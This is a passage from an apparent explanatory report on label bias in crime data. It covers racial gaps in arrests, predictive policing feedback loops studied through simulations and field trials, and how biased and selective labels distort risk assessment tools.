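The other explanation is distrust. Detectives often need victims and witnesses to identify a suspect, and people who have seen police misconduct or repeated street stops may refuse to help. Some also fear retaliation. Distrust is compatible with the higher reporting rates of Black victims, because someone can call 911 during an attack and later decline to testify. If this explanation is right, heavy drug enforcement could make robberies in the same neighbourhood harder to solve.

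The database has almost no information on cooperation. It does show when police closed a case because the victim would not cooperate, which happened about equally often for Black and White victims. But police can use this category only when they have already identified the offender and have enough evidence for an arrest. It misses witnesses who never named a suspect, so the similar rates are weak evidence against the distrust explanation.

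Neglect and distrust could both contribute to the gap, and part of it may come from differences in which incidents agencies submit. An agency that fails to submit incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every case. Some places also require officers to make an arrest after domestic violence. In the data, police made an arrest in 82% of simple assaults in Vermont but in fewer than 35% in Arkansas, and police work alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

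### The regression model and its failed checks

The same study used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether the details of each crime explained the racial gap. The model included the age, sex and race of the offender and victim, whether they knew each other, any weapon or injury, and features of the police agency. With these factors held equal, the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for a White offender than for a Black one. For assault they were 3 to 4% higher, and for murder and rape there was no statistically significant difference.

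The racial make-up of the agency's caseload was much more strongly associated with arrest. The estimated odds of arrest for a simple assault were about 44% lower at an agency where 80% of violent offenders were Black than at one where 20% were. This again suggests that place matters more than the individual offender's race.

However, the model failed its checks. If such a model is correct, its estimate for race should stay about the same when researchers refit it to a different mix of cases. Fogliato and colleagues refitted theirs many times, and the estimate changed with the cases. When the victim was White, White offenders were usually more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. For assault, White offenders were more likely to be arrested at agencies with a more even racial mix of offenders, but the difference was weak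 or reversed at agencies where nearly all offenders were of one race. The researchers concluded that the model could not be used to establish an effect of race on arrest, and that the results of earlier studies with similar models may have depended on which cases they included.

In incidents from 2003 to 2012, Lantz and Wenger also found that arrests were less likely when the offender was Black. They then looked only at crimes that a Black and a White person committed together, so that the victim, the place and the police agency were the same for both. In those cases, the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested. Police may therefore treat individual Black suspects more harshly even while solving a smaller share of the crimes that Black people commit. A label reflects both, and in the 16-state data the lower rate of solved crimes has the larger effect.

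### Is a violent arrest a nearly unbiased label?

Many researchers test risk assessment tools on violent rearrest because they expect it to have less racial bias than rearrest for any offence. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased measure of criminal involvement. The best evidence for this view is that the racial mix of attackers, as described by their victims, roughly matches that of the people police arrest for the same kinds of violence.

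The logic of that comparison is simple. If Black people make up a share s of the offenders and a share t of those arrested, and there are only two groups, the ratio of their detection rates is:

d(Black) / d(White) = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

Victims' descriptions of offenders come from a survey, not from police files, so biased policing cannot have produced them. In 2024, according to Tapp and Coen, victims who could describe the offender's race or ethnicity said the offender was Black in 28% of violent incidents, while Black people made up 12% of the population. Victims could not describe the offender's race or ethnicity in 19% of incidents, and their impressions can be wrong. But the survey is good evidence that police bias did not create the whole racial gap in violent arrests.

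Supporters of using violent arrest as a label also argue that officers have less discretion over a reported stabbing than over marijuana possession. They add that in police records of violent crime, Black offenders are less likely to be arrested than White ones, so unequal arrest rates cannot explain why Black people are over-represented among those arrested.

The second argument also counts against the claim that the label is nearly unbiased. In the 16 states, Black people were 41% of the offenders but about 34% of those arrested. For robbery, the shares were 76% and 62%. By the formula, the overall detection rate for Black offenders in crimes known to the police was about three quarters of the rate for White offenders.

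Unequal reporting may explain why the national comparison looks so much better. The survey includes unreported crimes, while the 16-state data include only crimes recorded by police. For simple assaults in which both people were of the same race, multiplying the arrest rates by the 2023 reporting rates for all violence gives a detection rate of 23% for Black offenders and 24% for White offenders. With the 2024 reporting rates, the figures are 21% and 28%. Black victims' higher reporting rates could therefore cancel nearly all of the gap in arrests or only a small part of it, depending on the year. This rough calculation combines different years, places and kinds of violence, but it shows how a bias at the second filter could largely disappear in the national totals.

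Even a perfect match in the totals would not make the labels accurate everywhere. Suppose police arrest 60% of White robbers and 40% of Black robbers in one city, and the reverse in another city with the same numbers of each. The combined rates are equal, but the labels in each city are biased. This is Fogliato and colleagues' main objection, and it is serious because a court uses a risk assessment tool in one place on people with particular criminal histories. A tool trained on arrests from all of Tennessee would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people common in Memphis. A tool that predicts violent rearrest would also tend to underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

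Beck and Blumstein's claim therefore holds up fairly well for national averages by race, but it is a poor reason to trust the labels in a particular dataset. Arrests for violent crimes probably have less racial bias than drug arrests. Their remaining bias can run in the opposite direction, so switching from drug arrests to violent arrests may change which group's offenders are missing from the data.

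Researchers cannot correct this bias with the incident database alone, because it leaves out unreported crimes and doesn't identify offenders. Without knowing whether ten robberies had ten offenders or one, they cannot calculate detection rates per person. A small group of people commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

### Searching the records for unusual reporting

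Where there is no good victim survey, researchers have looked for signs of poor reporting in the crime records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado et al., 2026) presents a method that compares each part of a city with other parts that have similar records, and tests it on 1.86 million crime records from Mexico City from 2016 to January 2025.

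The method divides the city into small cells and keeps the 1,058 with at least 30 records. For each cell, it builds a profile from the times and days of the crimes, the mix of offences, the delay before people reported them and the long-term trend. A neural network then learns which cells resemble each other, and the method picks the 32 most similar ones as peers. Most of these peers are not neighbours, with a typical distance of about 11 km. The final score, called Neighbor Profile Divergence, is one minus the weighted average similarity between a cell's profile and those of its peers:

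NPD(i) = 1 − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pᵢ · pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the profile of cell i, scaled to length one, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of peer j, which is larger for closer peers. A score of zero means the profiles are identical. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues flagged the 53 cells with the highest scores, and 45 of them stayed on the list for every number of peers tested, from 10 to 45. The top five cells each had 32 to 45 recorded incidents, fewer than the 52 to 80 predicted from their peers.

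Those five cells may have too few crimes for a reliable profile. They are just above the cut-off of 30 records, while the average cell has about 1,760. If 33 crimes are spread over 24 hours of the day, many hours will have one crime or none, and the profile can look strange by chance. The researchers say the score does not just detect low counts, and across all cells it is only moderately correlated (0.36) with how far a cell's count differs from the count expected from its peers. Still, someone using the method should first check how often random variation alone would give a cell of that size a high score.

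A high score also doesn't show why an area's profile is unusual. Residents may not call the police, officers may work differently there, or the area may have a market, a bus station or different kinds of crime. The researchers had no independent count of offences, and they present the score as a way to choose areas for further investigation.

The method can also miss the most damaging kinds of underreporting. If half of all offences in an area go unreported, evenly across hours and types of crime, the area's profile and score barely change. The separate comparison of crime counts could reveal the loss, but only if similar areas report more fully. If they all underreport, as poor neighbourhoods that share a distrust of the police might, they look normal beside each other. The method also cannot give the detection rate for any group of people, because it has data on places but not on offenders.

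## What happens when predictions decide where police patrol

Some police departments use predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from past records. Place-based versions identify small areas for officers to patrol. If officers find offences there, the new records go into the next forecast. The forecasts therefore help create the data that researchers would use to train and test the next model.

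PredPol, founded in 2012, was one of the first companies to sell such software to American police, and two of its founders published the method. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side and calculates a crime rate for each box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. If ω is 0.1 per day, the increase halves about every seven days. Officers get a map of the boxes with the highest rates and patrol them when they are not answering calls. The sum includes only recorded crimes, so an unreported burglary does not raise the rate, and the formula forecasts recorded crime rather than all crime.

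There seems to be no public count of the police departments that use place-based prediction in 2026. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) cites a figure of almost 60 American cities using PredPol in 2015. Baltimore began using predictive tools in about 2018. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) still treats place-based prediction as promising, though with mixed results so far. British police have piloted or used AI to predict crime hot spots, according to SPRITE+'s *Policing and AI*. Other systems pick out people instead of places. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page discusses a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and tell local police which drivers to pull over.

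### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how forecasts and records can reinforce each other. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, and their proportions represent the crime records so far. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it names. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball with the same letter to the urn. The other district gets no new ball that day, even if crime occurs there.

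In the model, the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to a district with a crime rate of 10%, and the same relationship between crime and discovery holds in both districts. Under this assumption, which is generous to the police, any error in the records comes only from where the officer goes.

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The share of A balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, which is set by the starting number of each kind of ball. With one ball of each kind, every final split is equally likely. With 60 A balls and 40 B balls, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, the final share of A will probably be between 50% and 70%. The old imbalance tends to persist, and further patrolling never reveals that the crime rates are the same.

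Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If B's share of the urn is x, the chance that the next new ball is a B is:

0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)]

When B's share of the balls is 50%, the chance that the next new ball goes to B is 52.4%, and when its share is 80%, the chance is 81.5%. Because the chance is always a little higher than B's current share, the share tends to rise. The officer then goes to B more often, and B gets still more of the new balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100% in the long run, although B would get only 52.4% of patrols if they were proportional to crime.

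However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to reach. Ignoring chance fluctuations, an urn that starts with equal numbers would reach nine B balls for every A ball only after the number of A balls had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. When crime rates are this close, the starting records matter much more in practice than which area would eventually dominate. A larger difference in crime speeds up the process, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period.

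Ensign and colleagues simulated a faster version with data from Oakland, California, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the area with the most drug records (609) with the area with the second most (379) and with a randomly chosen area (7). They used estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. By these estimates, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second area and 61.0% when paired with the random one. In both simulations, its share of patrols approached 100% within 1,000 days.

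Crime reports from residents reduce the problem, because they add balls for both districts wherever the officer is. Let w be the weight of the officer's discoveries and 1 − w the weight of residents' reports, and suppose that residents report crime at its true rate. B's share then settles at the value of x where its share of the new balls equals its share of the urn:

x = λ_B(1 − w + wx) / [λ_B(1 − w + wx) + λ_A(1 − wx)]

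With reports alone (w = 0), x equals B's true share of crime. With equal weights and crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, x is 73%, while B's true share is 67%. So adding reports stops the runaway process, but x still settles too high, by a fairly small amount in this example. This result assumes that residents of both districts report the same share of crimes.

### Discounting what patrols discover

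Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards more of the discoveries from places where officers were already likely to go. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is for the other district. If 90% of the balls are for district A, the officer discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

If both districts have a crime rate of 10%, then over 1,000 days the officer would visit A about 900 times and find 90 crimes, and visit B about 100 times and find 10. The correction keeps 9 crimes from each district, so the new records correctly show equal crime. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares whether it used only discovered crimes or reported crimes as well.

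Police could apply the correction without changing the forecasting software, since it only filters the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested this with PredPol's method, training it on the latest 180 days of records and repeating a simulated year 300 times. The share of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but still fluctuated around the correct value with it. Some fluctuation is unavoidable because the filter discards so much data (82 of the 100 discoveries in the example above).

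The filter also can't correct for differences in detection unrelated to the number of visits, because it removes only the bias that the forecasts add. If two districts have equal crime but officers find offences twice as easily in A, because people there sell drugs outdoors, the corrected urn settles at two thirds A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports don't track crime.

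### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac (2016), whose *To predict and serve?* tested what PredPol's published method would do with real police records. They needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police, so they built a synthetic population with Oakland's demographics and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

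The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records from 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas where most residents had low incomes and were not White. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the PredPol method on the drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. The forecasts reproduced the pattern already in the records, with no feedback from new patrols.

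A second simulation added feedback by increasing the recorded crimes in every flagged square by 20% and including the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between flagged squares and other squares grew larger than in the original run. This shows how the method responds when patrols record more crime in flagged squares, but the simulation can't show how many extra offences real patrols would find, because the 20% was an assumption.

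PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use forecasts PredPol had made for a police department. Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. Their data included incidents whether or not they ended in arrest. She argues that any police records will be biased if police attention or public reporting varies between places.

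Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replies that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that research finds most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This reasonably supports using the map to estimate drug use, but gives less support for using it to estimate drug dealing, which can be concentrated in a few outdoor markets. Part of the 200-fold gap may therefore reflect where dealers work. The result about feedback doesn't depend on the map, because extra discoveries in flagged squares would distort even initially accurate records.

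### Victim reports in Bogotá

If crimes discovered by patrols cause the feedback, a police department could try to avoid it by training its software only on crimes that victims report. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this approach with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across 19 districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

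Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and victimization rate. They then randomly deleted crimes so that the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained two models similar to PredPol's on about four years of data, one using all the crimes and the other using only the reported ones. On each of 189 test days, they picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide grid squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

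The model trained on all crimes put about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes put too few in districts where victims report a smaller share of crimes and too many in districts where they report more. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), and it received 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, received 126.1% of its correct number, an average of 3.3 hot spots too many.

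Kennedy has more residents than Usaquén and, in the survey, had about 1.6 times as many victims, but 3.4 times as many victims who went to the police. A forecast trained on police reports would treat the 3.4 ratio as the difference in crime.

The reporting gap also changed how much crime a square needed to become a hot spot. In the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15% of crimes, the lowest true crime rate among the selected squares was on average 2.7 times the lowest rate among those selected in Kennedy. A much simpler model based on a moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the missing reports caused the errors, not PredPol's formula.

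Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The division raises every forecast in a district by the same factor, while the unreported crimes are scattered unevenly by chance. If 13% of victims report, two squares with ten crimes each might have three reports and none. Dividing by 0.13 gives about 23 crimes for the first square and still zero for the second.

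Wu and Frias-Martinez build the correction into the forecasting model. Their neural network estimates reporting rates from neighbourhood characteristics such as poverty, unemployment and the share of residents who don't speak English, and adjusts its forecasts during training. In tests on Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, its forecasts were fairer but less accurate than those of unadjusted models. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model that correctly predicted unreported crimes would appear to make mistakes when measured against police records.

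The Bogotá simulation does not include police officers, so its result comes from reporting alone and is not evidence about feedback. In another city, the direction of the error would depend on who reports crime. In the United States, Black victims report violence at least as often as White victims, according to surveys. Forecasts trained on victim reports there could lead police to send extra patrols to Black neighbourhoods because their residents call the police more.

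### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates both patrols and reports in Baltimore, and compares PredPol's method with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where recent crimes cluster. The study represents hot spots policing with a smoothed map of past crimes, which covers the last month in one version and a year or more in another.

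The simulation starts on 1 January 2019 and runs for 300 days with real crime records. Each day, the method assigns officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes there. Detected crimes go into the data for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault) and whether the data also included public reports. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

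PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police share in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But its allocation became less even across individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one.

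The direction of the racial trend depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol's method increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but in most settings it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods when the data covered all crimes. In the all-crimes simulations, the mostly White neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn were among those it over-policed most often. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, so at first the shift often narrowed the gap. Semsar and colleagues warn that if the simulations had run longer, the trend might have continued until White neighbourhoods received more police.

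Where the simulation includes public reports, it makes the strong assumption that every crime has the same 40% chance of being reported, regardless of neighbourhood or type of offence. This leaves out the differences in reporting that moved the hot spots in Bogotá. The simulation also treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so "over-policed" means that a neighbourhood gets more police than its share of recorded crime justifies. If the records already overstate crime in some neighbourhoods, an allocation that matches them would still count as fair.

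The detection rate probably exaggerates the feedback as well. Real officers discover only a small share of recorded crimes themselves, and a single patrol would not come across half of a neighbourhood's burglaries. The simulated officers also don't deter anyone. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their reporting and deterrence assumptions and recommend similar simulations for other cities before police adopt a system. The finding that different crime data can reverse the racial trend seems more reliable than the exact ranking of the three methods.

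### The Los Angeles trial

In field trials, researchers don't have to guess how officers behave. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders and directors of PredPol, as disclosed in the published version.

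The table adds up the results from the three divisions for Black, Latino and White people. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted because that division had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

| | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of those arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of arrests inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
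| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it. Arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

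The evidence for equal treatment is weaker than it first appears. Only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the division totals. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher on algorithm days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few arrests, the true increase could also be more than 15 points.

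Even a perfectly equal result would show only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts. If both sent officers to neighbourhoods that police had long patrolled too heavily, the racial mix of arrests would be equally biased on both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves were systematically biased. The trial is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so records from both could affect later maps, and any slow drift would affect both sides of the comparison.

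The trial provides evidence about one common use of the software, forecasting property crimes that victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues expect less reassuring results if police use arrests or discretionary offences as inputs. Akpinar and colleagues cite another experiment, in Pittsburgh, in which officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols. Patrols like those would add almost nothing to the arrest record, so they could hardly start a feedback loop through arrest data.

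### What patrols did to crime and arrests

Jabri compares patrolled areas of a map, called boxes, with similar boxes that officers were never shown. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol selected 24 boxes per district for each shift. On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating boxes the old way in the background. These serve as the comparison group because they had similar predicted risk, but officers were no longer told to patrol them. The analysis adjusts for each box's past crime and for the new boxes that replaced some of the old ones.

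Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000, compared with an average of 1.7, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Calls about gunshots also increased, perhaps because officers were close enough to hear the shots or because residents were more willing to call.

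In the urn model, a patrol can only add records, so the model captures only one of these opposite effects. If patrols prevent robberies, the recorded crime rate in a box falls and the software becomes less likely to select it again, so the loop corrects itself. If patrols uncover traffic offences and those offences go into the forecasts, the loop reinforces itself. Jabri concludes that the direction of feedback depends on which crimes the software uses. The jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents as inputs.

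Preventing offences and detecting them also affect labels differently. When a patrol prevents a robbery, the recorded label is correct because there was no offence to record. But the forecast also leads officers to notice traffic offences they would otherwise have missed, so people who commit these offences inside a forecast box are more likely to be caught than people who commit them elsewhere.

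When police patrolled a box, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. The difference between the two groups, relative to the arrests expected without patrols, was marginally significant inside the boxes (p = 0.085) and clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). Black people made up a disproportionate share of the additional arrests for traffic incidents.

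Jabri interprets this as a sign that patrol boxes make unequal enforcement worse. The study has no independent measure of who committed offences, so the result could also mean that patrols deterred White offenders more than Black ones. The study also lacks data on where officers went, so it estimates the effect of putting a box on the map, whether or not anyone patrolled it. Because the comparison starts from the arrests that would have happened anyway, it can show that patrols widened a racial gap but not how much of the original gap came from policing.

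## How biased labels differ from a biased sample

Collecting more records and giving extra weight to people from underrepresented groups are standard remedies for an unrepresentative sample. They don't correct the wrong labels that result when patrols and reporting skew arrest records, because a biased sample and biased labels affect different parts of what a model learns.

### The formal difference

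Let X stand for what a dataset records about a person, such as age and past arrests. A risk assessment tool should estimate P(Y* = 1 | X), the probability that someone with those characteristics will offend. Let S = 1 if a person is in the dataset. Sampling bias means that the people in the dataset differ from the population of interest:

P(X, Y* | S = 1) ≠ P(X, Y*)

In the simplest case, a person's chance of being in the dataset depends only on X. Among people with the same X, those in the dataset then offend as often as those outside it:

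P(Y* = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X)

Suppose a county releases 500 people under 25 and 500 older people, and 40% of the younger group and 20% of the older group go on to offend. A researcher has accurate labels for a sample of 400 younger and 100 older people. In the sample 36% offend, compared with 30% in the county, but the rates within each age group are still 40% and 20%. If the researcher counts each younger person 1.25 times and each older person five times, the sample matches the county's mix of ages and the overall rate is 30%.

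Label bias can occur even when the mix of people is right. If the detection rate d and the chance of a wrongful arrest f both depend on X, then:

P(Y = 1 | X) = d(X) × P(Y* = 1 | X) + f(X) × P(Y* = 0 | X)

A model trained on arrests learns to predict recorded offences, not all offences. Suppose the dataset includes all 1,000 people in two districts of equal size. In both districts, 40% of people commit a drug offence, and the police arrest nobody by mistake. If d, the share of offenders who are arrested, is 0.6 in one district and 0.3 in the other, the recorded rates are 24% and 12%. A dataset ten times as large would estimate the same two rates more precisely. Reweighting the districts would give an overall rate between 12% and 24%, still below the true rate of 40%.

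Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove a general version of this for linear regression. If the error in the label is correlated with the inputs, the estimated coefficients converge to the wrong values as the dataset grows, and the prediction errors are also correlated with the inputs.

The dataset also can't show which factor caused the difference. Recorded rates of 24% and 12% could come from equal offending with detection rates of 0.6 and 0.3, from a detection rate of 0.6 in both districts with offending rates of 40% and 20%, or from detection rates of 0.3 and 0.6 with offending rates of 80% and 20%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, that observational data alone can't separate biased labels from real differences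 between groups.

### Why the test set doesn't reveal the error

Researchers usually train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. In the two-district example, a model that predicts 24% and 12% would look perfectly calibrated, because the police arrested those shares of people in the test set. Compared with the true labels, its predictions are too low in both districts and wrongly rate one as twice as risky as the other.

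If researchers split a biased sample at random, the test set will be biased too, but they can expose the problem by testing the model on a new, representative sample. This doesn't expose label bias if the new sample comes from the same police force, because its labels contain the same error. Some recent definitions of label bias, such as the one in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), therefore cover test labels as well as training labels. They also distinguish label bias from random noise, which models usually tolerate much better.

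Biased test labels don't always lead to the wrong conclusion. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, corrupted labels in artificial data and in census data on income, then tested several fairness corrections. In most combinations, the corrupted test labels did not lead to a wrong evaluation. But with one method, some versions of the test labels made a model look unfair when it was fair on the true labels.

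A better sample can still have biased labels, as American risk assessment tools show. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which courts use far beyond Ohio, was based on 452 Ohio defendants, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). The newer Public Safety Assessment drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. The larger dataset should make a tool less dependent on one state's peculiarities, but it still contains no record of offences that police never detected.

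Switching the label from any rearrest to violent rearrest may reduce its racial bias, but it leaves fewer positive examples to learn from, which can make the sample problem worse. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes that violent rearrests are rare, which makes it hard to train a model to predict them.

### Offences or people

Researchers sometimes describe arrest data as a biased sample of crime and sometimes as biased labels. Either can be right, depending on what each row of the dataset represents.

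If each row of a dataset is an offence, an undetected offence is a missing row. The recorded offences are then a biased sample of all offences, because some were more likely to be detected than others. If each row is a person, as in the data used for a risk assessment tool, someone who committed an undetected offence is still in the data but has the wrong label. For example, Ben's cocaine offence is missing from a list of drug offences, but Ben is in the list of released prisoners, incorrectly labelled 0.

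The distinction affects what statisticians can correct. If they know the detection rate, they can weight recorded offences much as they would weight survey responses. In the earlier drug example, dividing the 60 and 20 people caught by the detection rates of 6% and 2% gives 1,000 offenders in each district. But the calculation doesn't identify the 940 people police missed in the first district or the 980 in the second, so the data still labels them as non-offenders.

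Label bias also goes by other names, which adds to the confusion. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use "measurement bias" for errors in either labels or inputs. They distinguish the choice of a stand-in, such as arrest for crime, from errors in recording it. "Label shift" sounds similar but means a change in the true rate of an outcome between training and use, for example because people start to offend less. If people behave as before but the police change whom they arrest, the relationship between the inputs and the label changes, which Brown and Dai class as "concept shift".

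### People with no outcome to observe

Tools that judges use before trial have another gap in their data. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. With D = 1 for release and D = 0 for detention, *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) defines it as follows:

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1, and Y is not observed if D = 0

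A biased label is recorded but wrong, as when a released defendant sells drugs without getting caught and is labeled 0. This differs from a selective label, which is missing, as it is for a detained defendant.

The released defendants are a biased sample of all defendants, and weighting usually cannot correct the bias. Judges probably use information that is missing from the data, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who seem to have stable families, and 6 of them offend. Of the 40 detained, 12 would have offended if released. The true rate is 18%, but a model trained on the released defendants estimates 10%. Weighting by recorded characteristics does not change the estimate, because those characteristics are the same for all 100 defendants.

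A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that statisticians can use this kind of randomness to estimate some of the missing outcomes. However, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) objects that the usual corrections assume everyone has some chance of release, but the law makes some people ineligible for bail. Researchers have not yet settled on a method. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five ways of treating cases in which Pennsylvania courts denied bail, and ask which are legally legitimate. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the difficulty as an evaluation problem, since the data come from the decisions that a new system is supposed to improve.

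Selective labels and biased labels can bias a model in opposite directions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) studies police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and set a lower threshold of suspicion for Black pedestrians. The officers also see behaviour that the data don't record.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 White pedestrians. In each group, 100 people behave suspiciously, and 30 of them carry contraband. Of the other 900, 45 carry contraband. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the suspicious White pedestrians.

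| | Searched | Found with contraband | Share of those searched | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pedestrians | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| Black pedestrians | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A model trained only on people officers searched would learn that White pedestrians are four times as likely as Black pedestrians to carry contraband. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and prove that in their model the predictions for Black pedestrians become more favourable, or at least no worse, as officers become more biased against them. But if a researcher assumes everyone officers didn't search was carrying nothing, the model learns the rates in the last column. Black pedestrians then look two and a half times as likely to carry contraband, although the true rate is 7.5% in both groups.

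Rearrest data resemble the last column. Nobody searched Ben, but his label is 0 instead of blank. The reversal result therefore gives little reason to trust rearrest labels. Rambachan and Roth explicitly assume that the outcome of each search is recorded without bias.

### The same error in prior arrests

When a tool uses prior arrests as an input, that input contains the same kind of error as the label. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "feature bias". Suppose two people have each sold drugs 50 times, one in a district where police detect 6% of sales and the other in one where they detect 2%. On average, the first will have three arrests and the second will have one. A model that uses only the number of arrests rates the first person as higher risk, although both have offended equally often.

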